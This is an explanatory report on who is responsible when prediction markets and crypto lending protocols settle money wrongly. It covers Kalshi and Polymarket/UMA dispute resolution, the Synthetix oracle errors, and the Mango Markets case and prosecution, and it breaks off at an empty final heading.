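# Who is responsible when automated adjudication settles money wrongly

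## What is automated settlement, and how does it go wrong?

In automated settlement, a program, a vote or an AI model decides who receives money under a contract, and payment follows without approval from a clerk, a court or the parties. The simplest example is the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders buy and sell these contracts on prediction markets, two of the best known being Kalshi and Polymarket. Kalshi is an exchange licensed by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of derivatives. Polymarket keeps its contracts and the money behind them on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and check.

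US exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that daily trading now sometimes passes $1 billion. The person or system that decides an event's outcome also decides who gets that money, and some of those decisions are wrong.

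### From wording to payout

An event contract starts as a set of written terms. A CFTC-licensed exchange may itself certify that a new contract complies with the law and list it without prior review. Kalshi's *PERFORM*, a template for contracts on whether an artist will perform at an event, defines what counts as performing and ranks the sources for deciding it, from the event's organisers down through the trade press to the television networks. If the organisers cancel the event, the contract resolves to No. If the artist dies, Kalshi pays a "last fair price" that it sets at its sole discretion. Small differences in the facts can greatly change the payment. Under Kalshi's *GOLFCUT* terms, on whether a golfer makes the halfway cut of a tournament, Kalshi pays the last fair price if the player withdraws before teeing off, but the contract resolves to No if the player withdraws a few holes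 later.

Trading comes next. A Yes share priced at 60 cents implies about a 60% chance of the event. The terms can still change during this period. On Polymarket, the written rules take precedence over the market's title, and the company may add "additional context" that, according to its *Resolution* page, cannot change the question's fundamental intent. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, traced 185,550 Polymarket questions through the blockchain record and found 1,549 such clarifications by a question's creator. In 83% of the cases that could be matched, the clarification came after the technical request for an answer existed but before anyone had proposed an answer. A trader may therefore buy a share under one text and have it settled under a longer one.

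Then the event happens, or fails to happen by the deadline, and evidence appears. A match can end before the league publishes the result, and the contract may forbid an answer until a later date still. Resolution, the decision on what happened, should wait until the evidence is out and the contract allows an answer. At Kalshi, an internal team checks the named source and a committee handles ambiguous cases (Kota 2026, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*). This takes from one hour to more than twelve after the market closes, depending mostly on when the source publishes, according to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes* page. On Polymarket, an outsider proposes an answer and puts up a bond, typically $750. Anyone who disagrees has two hours to object. If nobody does, the answer stands. Repeated objections send the question to a vote by holders of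 a token called UMA.

Objections are rare. Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes against 159,447 proposals, about 1%, and *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) reports 2,358 disputed markets, under 1% of those that settled through UMA. These figures measure how often someone objected, so they leave out wrong answers that nobody noticed within two hours.

Settlement is the payment that follows. Kalshi's terms promise it no later than the day after the contract expires, unless the outcome is under review. On Polymarket, a program records what each share is worth, and winners can then withdraw their money with no deadline. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part II* (2026), Nechepurenko found that the median market had its first withdrawal 182 seconds after the payout was recorded.

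Finality is the point after which a decision can no longer change, and it is reached in stages. First the answer can no longer be challenged, then the program records the payout, then the money is sent. A contract can also set its own point of finality. Kalshi ignores any revision of the underlying facts after a contract expires, so if a league corrects its leaderboard a week later, the original payment stands and is still correct under the contract.

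### Smart contracts and oracles

Polymarket holds its money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out by rule, without an operator's approval. The program cannot look up a football score because, as Kota explains, every computer on the network must repeat its calculation and reach the same result. If it fetched a web page, two computers reading the page a minute apart might get different scores, and the network could no longer agree on who had won.

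Someone or something, called an oracle, must therefore first write the answer onto the blockchain as a fixed entry that every computer reads the same way. Price feeds, which report asset prices, are one kind of oracle and suit questions with numerical answers. For questions that call for judgement, platforms use staff, bonded proposals backed by a vote, or, more recently, AI models. A few contracts need no oracle because the program can read the answer from the ledger itself. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, gives the example of a bet on how much money a blockchain service will hold at the end of the year. In every other case, the smart contract guarantees that the money follows the oracle's answer but cannot check whether that answer is true.

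### What one wrong answer costs

Polymarket locks $1 behind each pair of Yes and No shares, according to its *How Positions Work* page, so the smart contract for a market with 100,000 of each holds $100,000. If buyers paid an average of 60 cents for Yes and 40 cents for No, $60,000 of that came from Yes buyers and $40,000 from No buyers.

The event happens. If the oracle correctly reports Yes, the Yes holders collect $100,000, a gain of $40,000, and the No holders lose their $40,000. If it wrongly reports No, the No holders collect the $100,000, and the Yes holders lose their $60,000 stake and the $40,000 they had won.

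While the money is still in the contract, someone with the power to correct the settlement can do so without any extra money. Once the No holders have withdrawn, the contract is empty, and paying the Yes holders takes another $100,000. That might come from the No holders, if anyone can find them, from the platform, or from whoever gave the wrong answer. The proposer's $750 bond would cover less than 1% of it. A bookmaker who pays the wrong customer still owes the right one, but a prediction market's customers bet against each other. The platform that settles wrongly has therefore neither gained nor lost on the bet, and nothing in the mechanism itself makes it owe the Yes holders.

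The same arithmetic gives people a reason to cause errors. Liu and colleagues point out that losing shares trade near zero once the true result is plain. At 2 cents each, $1,000 buys 50,000 No shares in the example, which pay $50,000 if the buyer can push the resolution to No. Trading also continues while the outcome is in doubt. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* records 2,347 markets where people were still trading within 24 hours of a dispute. Someone who panics and sells Yes shares at 30 cents during that day loses money to the error but holds no shares at payout, so a later repayment to holders would not reach them.

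### Five kinds of error

Liu and colleagues divide wrong answers into benign errors and manipulation. A finer division helps determine who should be held responsible, because each kind of fault starts with a different person.

| Kind of error | Invented example | Where it starts |
|---|---|---|
| False or corrupted source | A sports site shows 2–1 for a match that ended 1–1, and the contract pays on 2–1. | The data source, or whoever tampered with it |
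| Misread evidence | An AI judge mistakes a report on last year's final for this year's. | The decider |
| Ambiguous wording | "Will the bridge open in June?" One lane of four opens on June 30. | The drafter |
| Decider with a stake | A token holder with 40,000 No shares votes No against the evidence. | The voter |
| Faulty code or timing | A program takes the 4 p.m. price in London where the contract says New York. | The programmer or the proposer |

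The boundaries between these faults are less clear than in the table. *SoK* cites research that found evidence consistent with traders moving the price of bitcoin during the short window in which a contract takes its reading. In such a case, the feed is accurate and the code works as intended, but someone has manipulated the result. Timing faults are the most common and mostly the mildest. In Liu and colleagues' data, more than half of all challenges were to proposals made before the contract allowed an answer, an error that challenges are meant to catch.

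Disputing a proposed outcome does not always prevent a wrong settlement. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April settled as Yes, although no qualifying agreement existed. The contract had about $7 million in trading volume. Someone proposed Yes prematurely, someone else objected, and the voters still chose Yes. The result alone does not show whether they misread the rules or had money on the answer.

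### When no answer is clearly right

The mineral-deal contract was resolved incorrectly, but in other disputes the correct outcome is unclear. At the Super Bowl in February 2026, the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone during Bad Bunny's halftime show. Traders had put more than $47.3 million through a Kalshi market on who would perform and over $10 million through a similar one on Polymarket. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket resolved its market to Yes. Kalshi, whose rules excluded dancing or appearing on stage without singing or playing, judged the case unclear, froze trading and paid the last traded price, which was 26 cents for each Yes share and 74 cents for each No share.

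A workable test is whether several careful readers with no money at stake would agree on the outcome, given the contract's text and all the evidence. If they would, any other resolution is a clear error, or a misresolution in the strict sense. If they would split, as they plausibly would over Cardi B, the losing side's real complaint is about the drafting or how the platform used its discretion. Platforms write fallbacks for such cases, and the resulting payment can be correct under the contract and still leave almost everyone feeling cheated. Polymarket's fallback is an even split, which in the worked example would send $50,000 to each side. Kalshi's is the last price, which at the Cardi B figures would send $26,000 to Yes and $74,000 to No.

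Better drafting reduces disputes of this kind but does not eliminate them. Kalshi's *PERFORM* terms, in a version worded differently from the one Steptoe quotes, list nine things that count as a performance and twelve that do not, from DJ sets to deepfakes. They also require an artist to contribute "actively and perceptibly" to the music, so a dancer who mouths the words would not qualify. Future disputes will presumably involve cases that are on neither list.

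### Who might answer, and for what

Eight parties can have a share in a wrong settlement.

- The drafter, who wrote the terms. On an exchange this is usually the platform's own staff.
- The platform, which listed the contract, chose the way of resolving it and may have kept a right to review the outcome.
- The data source, such as a league or a newspaper, which may never have agreed to the role.
- The proposer or voter who supplied the answer. Polymarket describes proposing as open to anyone, though Nechepurenko notes that newer versions of the oracle can restrict it to an approved list.
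- The AI developer, meaning the company that trained the model.
- Whoever chose the AI as judge, wrote its instructions and selected the evidence it would see.
- The broker through whom a customer reached the market. Robinhood, for one, now offers event contracts.
- The regulator. The CFTC lets exchanges certify their own contracts, but in June 2026 it proposed to treat a lack of clear and objective resolution criteria as a reason for finding a contract contrary to the public interest.

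Answering for an error can mean explaining it, paying for it or correcting it. The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability mainly in terms of explaining. An actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. Paying falls under liability, the legal duty to compensate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* entry warns that people often mistake liability for the whole of responsibility. Correcting an error means changing the resolution or moving the money, so it depends on who has the power to do that.

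In practice, a party may meet one of the three duties without meeting the others. An exchange may explain its decision at length and owe nothing, while an insurer may pay without explaining anything. Liu and colleagues observe that where the token vote is final, the main deterrent to a corrupt vote is that the voters' own tokens would lose value, which would not compensate the traders they harmed. Most traders want the money. One Yes holder in the Cardi B market, for example, complained to the CFTC and asked for about $3,700.

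### The problem of many hands

With so many parties involved, each can blame another. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing, as the first of four barriers to accountability. The others are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer, and ownership without liability, in which software companies keep their rights in a product but disclaim liability for the harm it does.

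Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) that machine learning raises all four barriers. They imagine a model that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. If it performs as promised, its developers can attribute every missed cancer to the expected 6% error rate. Someone who runs an AI judge can make the same excuse, but it doesn't explain to the trader who lost money why the contract was resolved wrongly, or whether a review would have caught the error.

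In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) argues against blaming only individuals, which punishes people who could not have prevented the outcome, and against blaming only the organisation, which treats careless and careful people alike. Thompson also rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which closely fits token voting. If it clears one voter in a lopsided vote, it clears every other voter in the majority, and then nobody caused the result. Thompson instead counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present, so every voter in the majority keeps a share of the responsibility.

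A blockchain makes part of the problem easier because it records which addresses proposed, objected and voted. But as Nechepurenko stresses, an address does not identify the person who controls it, and one person may control several. Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance to watch a process and fix its flaws, so that someone is responsible if it later fails. These people should understand how the process works and be independent of those who profit from it. In a prediction market, most of the choices they would watch are ones the platform makes before the first trade: the wording, the source, who decides the outcome, and how long the money is held after the answer comes in.

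## Who paid when faulty price feeds moved money?

A lending protocol is a set of smart contracts that takes deposits of cryptocurrency and lends them out, using a price feed to value each borrower's collateral. It acts on a price almost immediately, whereas a prediction market usually leaves a couple of hours or more between the answer and the payment. If the feed is wrong, the contracts seize collateral or issue loans at the wrong price, and people then have to decide who bears the loss. They have done so by negotiation, by a vote of token holders and, after the Mango Markets affair of 2022, in a criminal court.

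### From a price to a liquidation

The pool's lenders do not know who the borrowers are and cannot pursue them, so every borrower locks up collateral worth more than the loan. Once a loan exceeds a limit fixed in the contracts, here 80% of the collateral's value, anyone may repay it and take collateral of equal value plus a bonus. This is called liquidation, and liquidators mostly use bots to find these loans. The bonus gives them a reason to act before the collateral is worth less than the loan and the lenders start to lose money.

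Suppose a borrower locks up 10 ETH (ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain) worth $3,000 each and borrows $20,000. The loan can be liquidated only if the price falls below $2,500. Then the feed wrongly reports $2,400. A liquidator repays the $20,000 and, with a 5% bonus, receives collateral that the contracts value at $21,000. At $2,400 each, that is 8.75 ETH, which sells for $26,250 on the open market. The borrower keeps the borrowed $20,000 and the remaining 1.25 ETH but loses $6,250, of which $1,000 is the ordinary bonus and $5,250 comes from undervaluing 8.75 ETH by $600 each.

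In general, if L is the loan, b the bonus, T the true price and F the feed's price, the borrower loses L(1 + b) × T/F − L. The formula holds as long as the collateral, at the feed's price, still covers the loan and the bonus. In the example, it holds down to a feed price of $2,100, at which the liquidator takes all 10 ETH. Below that price, the lenders also lose money. If the feed is too high, the lenders lose and the borrower gains. The table uses the same loan and a true price of $3,000 throughout.

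| Feed reports | What follows | Borrower | Lenders | Liquidator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,600 | Nothing, since the loan is at 77% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $2,400 | Liquidator pays $20,000 for 8.75 ETH | −$6,250 | 0 | +$6,250 |
| $300 | Liquidator pays $2,857 for all 10 ETH | −$10,000 | −$17,143 | +$27,143 |
| $30,000 | Borrower draws another $220,000 and never repays | +$210,000 | −$210,000 | 0 |

In the third row, $17,143 of the loan is left without collateral, and the borrower has no reason to repay it, so it becomes bad debt. Unless the protocol has reserves to cover it, the depositors bear the loss. In practice it falls on those who withdraw last, because the first to withdraw can still take out their full balance. Many real protocols let a liquidator repay only part of a loan at a time, which limits the harm from a brief error.

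### How feeds combine sources

A feed that copies a single exchange or data service also copies its mistakes. Operators therefore collect several prices and usually publish the median. If five sources report 0.99, 1.00, 1.00, 1.01 and 1,000, the median is 1.00, while the mean is about 201. With only two sources, the median equals the mean, and you can't tell from the calculation which source has failed.

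Chainlink supplies many of the price feeds that lending protocols use. Its *KRW / USD* page, which covers the feed for the price of the Korean won in dollars, lists the companies that run the feed's computers and gives the minimum number of responses. The feed writes a new price to the blockchain when the rate has moved by 0.15% or when a set interval, called the heartbeat, has passed. Between updates, contracts keep using the old price.

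Using several sources protects well against one broken source, but much less against a mistake that all the operators share or someone who has moved the market itself. Some contracts still rely on a single reading. *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*, an article by Gensyn, a company that designs AI-based oracles, cites a market on the temperature in Paris that settled in April 2026 from one airport sensor. The sensor's reading disagreed with all the other weather data for Paris, and one trader made more than $21,000 from the result. The authorities opened an inquiry into whether someone had tampered with the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.

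### The Korean won at Synthetix

Synthetix is a derivatives platform that issues tokens, called synths, which track the prices of currencies and commodities. Traders swap one synth for another at the feed's price, with no individual on the other side. Holders of the platform's own token, SNX, lock up their tokens to back the synths, so they bear the loss when a trader profits from a wrong price.

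In 2019 Synthetix ran its own price oracle. The security researcher samczsun, in *So you want to use a price oracle*, describes it as an average of a secret set of feeds, so traders could not check the sources. On June 25 one source began intermittently reporting the Korean won at 1,000 times its true rate. The oracle could discard outliers, but Synthetix explained the same day that an earlier, unrelated outage had left only two sources for the won, and that its monitoring had missed the outage. The oracle averaged the two. If the other source was right, the published price was about 500 times the true rate.

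A trading bot detected the fault and traded in and out of synthetic won while the fault lasted. By Synthetix's count, the bot made more than $1 billion in under an hour, though nobody could have cashed in anything close to that sum. The Block's *Synthetix suffers oracle attack, more than 37 million synthetic ether exposed* reported a gain of over 37 million units of synthetic ether and noted that so few people traded the token elsewhere that its dollar value was hard to determine.

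After users raised the alarm, Synthetix's chief technology officer stopped the oracle from sending prices, which froze all trading and transfers. The company then reached the bot's owner, who agreed to reverse the trades in return for a bug bounty, a reward for exposing a flaw, which the project paid. The outcome therefore depended on one officer's ability to stop the oracle and the owner's willingness to cooperate. If the owner had refused, Synthetix would have needed a court order to undo the trades or a way to override its own ledger.

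Gensyn's article attributes the 2019 error to a Chainlink node, but Synthetix's earlier account attributes it to Synthetix's own oracle and mentions Chainlink as a partner for building a better one. A trader who had relied on Gensyn's article would have pursued the wrong company.

Chainlink made an error of its own in February 2020, when its silver feed went wrong. Synthetix's *SIP-65*, a proposal to change the platform's code, describes the fault as a mispricing of silver to gold. Synthetix's *Update on XAG pricing incident* attributed it to human error, not an exploit, but added that a wrong price endangers the platform and its SNX holders whatever the cause. Synthetix responded by adding the check described in *SIP-65*. Before each exchange, the protocol compares the current price of both synths with the price at the last exchange. If either has moved by more than a set threshold, the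 protocol blocks the trade and suspends the synth until a governing body, the protocolDAO, investigates and reactivates it.

A circuit breaker like this would have caught the won error easily. It also gives particular people the job of deciding whether a price is real, which is close to what Thompson recommends. But a genuine crash looks the same as a broken feed, and a lending protocol that stops liquidations during a real crash accumulates bad debt.

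### Mango Markets

In the Mango case, the price feed worked, but the trader Avraham Eisenberg manipulated the market price. Mango Markets was an exchange and lending protocol on the Solana blockchain that accepted positions in its own thinly traded token, MNGO, as collateral. In October 2022, Eisenberg used two addresses to trade MNGO futures with himself while pushing up the token's price on other platforms. According to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*, the price rose from $0.04 to a peak of $0.91. At those prices, a position worth $4 million at the start would count as $91 million at the peak. Eisenberg borrowed about $114 million against the inflated collateral (other reports say $110 million to $120 million). When the price fell back, the protocol was left with bad debt, as in the last row of the table above.

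Using the median price from several exchanges would have given limited protection, because the reported prices came from real trades and one buyer can move the price of a small enough token on every exchange the feed uses. The weakness was that the people who ran the protocol had decided to accept such a token as collateral for so much borrowing.

Mango's token holders governed it by voting on proposals through a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO). On its forum, Eisenberg offered $67 million, enough to repay users in full, on condition that Mango would not press for criminal charges. The voters agreed and let him keep $47 million as a bounty. Blockworks' *DAO behind Mango Markets votes for SEC settlement* mentions a failed vote on a deal to repay about half the loan, which was probably an earlier version of the offer. If depositors did get everything back, the $47 million came from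 the protocol's own funds, so the token holders who had voted for the deal bore the loss.

Despite the settlement, Mango Labs, a company behind the protocol, sued Eisenberg for the money, and his lawyers replied that the vote had resolved the dispute. The exchange voted to close in January 2025, according to DL News' *Mango Markets* coverage, but the dispute over what the parties owe each other has continued. Law360's *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al* (2026) records a contract suit by Eisenberg against Mango Labs in federal court in Wyoming.

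### The prosecution of Avraham Eisenberg

Police arrested Eisenberg in December 2022. US prosecutors charged him with commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, which covers schemes to obtain money by false statements sent electronically. He argued that his trading strategy was legal. In 2024 a jury convicted him on all three counts.

In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, set the verdict aside. He vacated the two commodities convictions because New York was the wrong place to try them, which leaves prosecutors free to try again elsewhere. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence showed no false statement. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that the judge found Mango had no terms of service and had never required users to promise repayment. Its interface only offered a function labelled "borrow",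 which he thought could as well have been labelled "access collateral". He also found that Eisenberg had not lied about the value of his collateral, because the platform measured it automatically.

Prosecutors filed their appeal brief on December 22, 2025. They argue that borrowing something plainly means intending to repay it. They say the judge overlooked Mango's user guide, which told borrowers that they owed interest and had to keep their accounts above a minimum "Health Ratio" until they had repaid the loan. They add that fraud has never required a written contract. They also argue that the software did not make the case special, because banks use programs to approve loans too, and because people controlled Mango's program and paused it after the attack.

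The appeal was pending in January 2026. If prosecutors win, the appeals court can restore the jury's wire fraud verdict without a new trial. Eisenberg is serving a four-year sentence for possessing child sexual abuse material, which investigators found when they arrested him.

### Is whatever the code permits allowed?

Some in the industry hold that "code is law", meaning that any action the software allows is legitimate. The argument is that everyone who uses a protocol can read its rules beforehand and accepts them by taking part. Eisenberg's acquittal gives this view some support, because the judge looked at what the platform required of its users and found no promise to repay.

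The ruling is narrower than the slogan, however. It concerns whether Eisenberg lied, which is only one way for a taking to be unlawful, and it left open whether he could keep the money against a civil claim. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points to a further limit. The court accepted that a platform's functions can shape what its users may expect of one another, but it disregarded those functions when assessing the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms, and instead judged that conduct by its effect on the broader market. A trader who moves the price of bitcoin to win an event contract could therefore have little defense in the code of the venue that pays out.

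The acquittal also depended on missing written terms. Terms that forbid manipulation or state a duty to repay would supply much of what the judge found lacking. Jurors have convicted in similar cases without much difficulty. Eisenberg's jury convicted him, and Law360's *Cyber Consultant Convicted Of $53M Uranium Finance Heist* reports that another Manhattan jury needed about two hours to convict a man accused of taking more than $53 million from a crypto exchange.

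The protocols' own conduct also conflicts with the slogan. Synthetix and Mango both stopped their systems when the result became intolerable, then negotiated for the return of the money. If the code's result had been final, neither would have had grounds to ask for anything back.

### Who paid, and who did not

| Party | Synthetix, 2019 | Mango Markets, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Nothing beyond the halt in trading | Promised full repayment |
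| Treasury and token holders | The bounty | Up to $47 million |
| Whoever profited | Gave up the gains for a bounty | Returned $67 million, kept $47 million |
| Feed operator | Synthetix itself, which repaired the feed | Nothing, as the feed reported real prices |

Users did fairly well in both cases because the person holding the money was willing to negotiate and was paid to do so. The size of the payment depended more on bargaining power than on fault. Eisenberg kept 41% of what he took, even though he had caused the loss, because he held assets he could sell. The bot's owner had not caused the loss but had less bargaining power, since Synthetix had frozen the tokens and few outsiders would buy them.

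No court held a feed operator liable in any of these episodes, and there seems to be no reported judgment against one elsewhere. In 2019 the operator and the injured platform were the same organisation. After the 2020 silver error, for which another company's staff were at fault, Synthetix's published response was to protect itself against further errors. A borrower who loses collateral to a bad price would usually have no contract with the feed's operator and would have to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs. The operator could reply that the people running the protocol chose the feed and decided how far to rely on it.

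## How do prediction markets settle disputed outcomes?

Price feeds cannot settle questions such as whether a president wore a suit or a singer performed, so someone has to judge the evidence. Polymarket leaves contested questions to the holders of a token, while Kalshi's own staff decide them. Both platforms write the questions and keep some influence over the answers.

### From a proposal to a vote on Polymarket

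Polymarket avoids human judgement where it can. In its "up or down" markets, traders bet on whether an asset's price will rise over a set period, such as an hour. Chainlink supplies an average price at the start and another at the end, and the program pays those who bet Up if the second is equal to or higher than the first. These markets skip the challenge period, so traders cannot object before payment if the feed is wrong.

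UMA handles the other questions. A proposer who posts the $750 bond earns a reward for a correct answer and loses the whole bond for a wrong or premature one. A challenger must post an equal bond and receives half of the proposer's if right, according to UMA. Someone with no shares in the market risks $750 to win $375, and can expect to profit only if they are more than two-thirds sure of being right. Traders with large positions have more reason to object. *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* (Shepstone, 2026) argues that the bond deters most small traders even when they have evidence of an error.

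The first challenge to a proposed answer opens a new round of proposals, and if nobody challenges the new answer in time, it stands. UMA's voters still rule on the first answer, but the market does not use their ruling, according to OpenZeppelin's *UMA OOReporter Audit* (2026), a security review of UMA's code. The vote decides who receives the money only if someone challenges the second answer too. Both sides then have one to two days to post evidence in UMA's chat channels, and the vote takes about two more days.

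### How token holders vote

Token holders must stake, or lock up, their tokens before voting, and each staked token counts as one vote. Voters submit encrypted votes for 24 hours and reveal them over the next 24. They can also answer that the proposal came too early. UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ* justifies the secrecy with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer that people who cannot coordinate tend to choose because each expects the others to choose it. On a factual question, UMA expects that answer to be the truth.

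A result needs at least 5 million votes and the support of 65% of all staked tokens, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0*. Suppose holders have staked 20 million tokens and use 12 million to vote Yes and 3 million to vote No. Yes has 80% of the votes cast but only 60% of the stake, so the question goes to another vote. A group with more than 35% of the stake can therefore block a decision, but it needs 65% to decide the outcome alone.

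Voters who stake UMA tokens earn roughly 16% to 21% a year, and they lose 0.1% of their stake for each vote they miss or get wrong. The lost tokens go to the voters who got it right. Since UMA treats the majority's answer as the right one, a voter who sees that the majority is mistaken loses money by voting accurately. The penalty is also small compared with what a voter could win by trading. A voter with $1 million of UMA staked loses $1,000 for voting with the minority, while 50,000 winning shares pay $50,000. If a voter who holds those shares is on the winning side of the vote, the penalty falls on the people who voted against it.

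When UMA launched its current system in 2023, it set the penalty for not voting so that missing every vote would roughly cancel out a holder's staking rewards. Barron's (2026) counted 354 UMA votes tied to Polymarket in March, and a holder who missed all of them would have lost about 30% of their stake in a month. Holders therefore have a strong reason to vote on everything, including questions they have not studied, and the safest vote is the one they expect the largest holders to cast.

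### Polymarket's say in the answer

Polymarket leaves the vote to UMA's token holders, but it influences who may propose an answer and which text the voters apply. Until 2025 anyone could propose an answer, and many people did so too early. In July 2025, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a version of the oracle that Polymarket would manage, and UMA's token holders approved it on August 6. Polymarket can now restrict proposals on a given market to a whitelist of addresses, but anyone may still challenge an answer. The first list had 37 addresses. Some belonged to employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, according to The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025).

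UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. UMA then loosened the entry requirement to five proposals with 95% accuracy over six months, and by November the whitelist had 177 addresses. The whitelist probably contributed to declines that large, but comparing two single months cannot separate its effect from a change in the mix of markets.

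Another widely used figure is weaker evidence. *The Proposer Whitelist*, part of PolymarketGuide's independent handbook, puts the listed proposers' accuracy over the previous three months at 99.7%, against 85.8% for everyone else. But Risk Labs had picked most of the outsiders on the list for their accuracy in those same three months, so their scores were bound to be high.

Critics objected that most addresses on the list of approved proposers were bots, and that the real weakness was in how proposals were checked rather than how they were made. Risk Labs replied that Polymarket had asked for the list and could decide how to apply it. PolymarketGuide's *Whitelist* says most markets now accept only listed proposers.

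Polymarket influences outcomes more directly by clarifying its own rules. UMA has displayed these clarifications to voters since May 2025. Voters are only required to consider them, but UMA has never overturned one, according to an analysis that Shepstone cites. In 2025, Donald Trump mentioned China at a crypto summit, and traders who had bet that he would do so expected to win. Polymarket then issued a clarification that the remark did not count, and the market resolved to No. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Polymarket ruled that this was not an "invasion" because the contract required an operation intended to establish control over territory.

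The Venezuelan ruling is defensible on the wording, but Polymarket wrote and interpreted that wording and could still tell a disappointed trader that an independent oracle had decided. Chepkova (2026) reports in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* that outsourcing the decision also strengthened Polymarket's argument that it was a decentralised offshore system outside the CFTC's reach. The investor Nic Carter thinks settling disputes "should be Polymarket's responsibility".

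### How Kalshi's staff decide

Kalshi names its settlement sources in the contract terms it files with the CFTC. For sport these are typically the league and outlets such as the Associated Press and ESPN, for weather the US National Weather Service, and for economic data the agency that publishes the figure. For cryptocurrency prices, Kalshi takes a reading every second during the last minute, discards the highest 20% and the lowest 20%, and averages the remaining 36, so a spike of a few seconds has little effect.

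Kalshi's markets team decides whether the named source has confirmed the outcome. Traders can press a "Request to Settle" button, but this is only a suggestion. Under the rulebook, the board's Outcome Review Committee can make a binding decision in hard cases. Kalshi can also use Rule 6.3(c) to settle at the last traded price if it considers the outcome impossible to resolve. According to Shepstone, traders cannot trigger a committee review and have no formal arbitration or independent appeal, only email support and complaints on Discord.

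Publicity can take the place of an appeal, as when Kalshi wrongly graded a set of American football contracts and paid traders in full only after a newsletter's coverage had spread widely. Kalshi refused to change its decision on a 2025 market about the Oscars' television audience, where traders said it had paid the wrong side. In a soccer market, it offered no option for a draw, and when the match went to extra time, the contract resolved against bettors on both sides. More careful settlement could not have fixed that contract, because the error was in the list of outcomes.

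The Massachusetts attorney general has complained that Kalshi "writes the rules for the contract, determines the basis for settlement" and runs the whole process within its own company. Kalshi has a weaker motive to cheat than a token holder with a position, because its customers bet against each other, but it has a reason to defend the contract wording it drafted. The same applies to customers who trade through Robinhood or Coinbase, because those companies pass event contract trades on to Kalshi and accept its decision. The advantage of this arrangement is that traders always know who decided, and Kalshi can correct its mistakes.

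### Five contested settlements

The Ukraine minerals market of March 2025 is the clearest case of voters settling a market wrongly. They chose Yes although no deal existed. One holder cast about 5 million tokens through three accounts, an estimated 25% of the vote. A holder with 25% could not win alone under the current 65% rule, so many others must have agreed or gone along. Polymarket called the case "unprecedented" and paid no refunds.

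The dispute over **Zelensky's suit** arose from the contract's wording. The contract asked whether the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. He came to the NATO summit in June in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders disagreed about whether that was a suit without a tie or a matching set. Reported trading volume was between $200 million and $240 million. Both a Yes and a No proposal were challenged, and the voters chose No (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026, *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*). Careful readers with nothing at stake could easily have disagreed, so this was probably not a misresolution in the strict sense.

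It is less certain whether better drafting would have prevented the dispute. Wen and colleagues gave four language models, released in 2025 or earlier, the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes, and asked them to pick out the disputed ones. The best model was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports and slow official confirmation. The result could equally mean that the models were poor at spotting weak wording. The word "suit", for example, seems clear until someone wears a jacket that only arguably counts as one. The same difficulty arose in June 2026 with a $345 million market on peace with Iran. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports that traders disagreed on whether an interim agreement met the requirement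 of a "permanent" peace.

President Trump signed the funding bill that ended the 2025 US government shutdown late on the evening of November 12, and federal employees returned to work from November 13. A contract on the shutdown's end date or length can pay different people depending on whether its terms count the signature, the reopening or an official notice. Anyone who settles the contract by the wrong event has made a timing error, even if they have every fact right.

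Cardi B's appearance at the 2026 Super Bowl caused another dispute over wording, because Kalshi and Polymarket had worded their contracts differently. Kalshi's terms excluded dancing alone. Polymarket's relied partly on a consensus of credible reporting, and most major outlets had described her as performing. Cohen (2026), in *Prop bet chaos as Kalshi calls Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo*, reports that someone also challenged Polymarket's Yes before it became final. Traders who treated the contracts as identical took the greatest risk. Someone might have bought Yes on Kalshi at 40 cents and No on Polymarket at 55 cents, expecting to collect $1 for 95 cents whatever happened. Kalshi paid 26 cents for the Yes, and Polymarket paid nothing for the No.

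The Paris temperature market of April 2026 is the only case that may have begun with a corrupted source, an airport sensor that disagreed with the other weather data for the city. If a contract names one sensor and that sensor is wrong, whoever settles the market by the contract's terms will get the facts wrong. A vote helps little unless the terms let voters reject a reading they have reason to distrust.

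### Do the voters have money on the answer?

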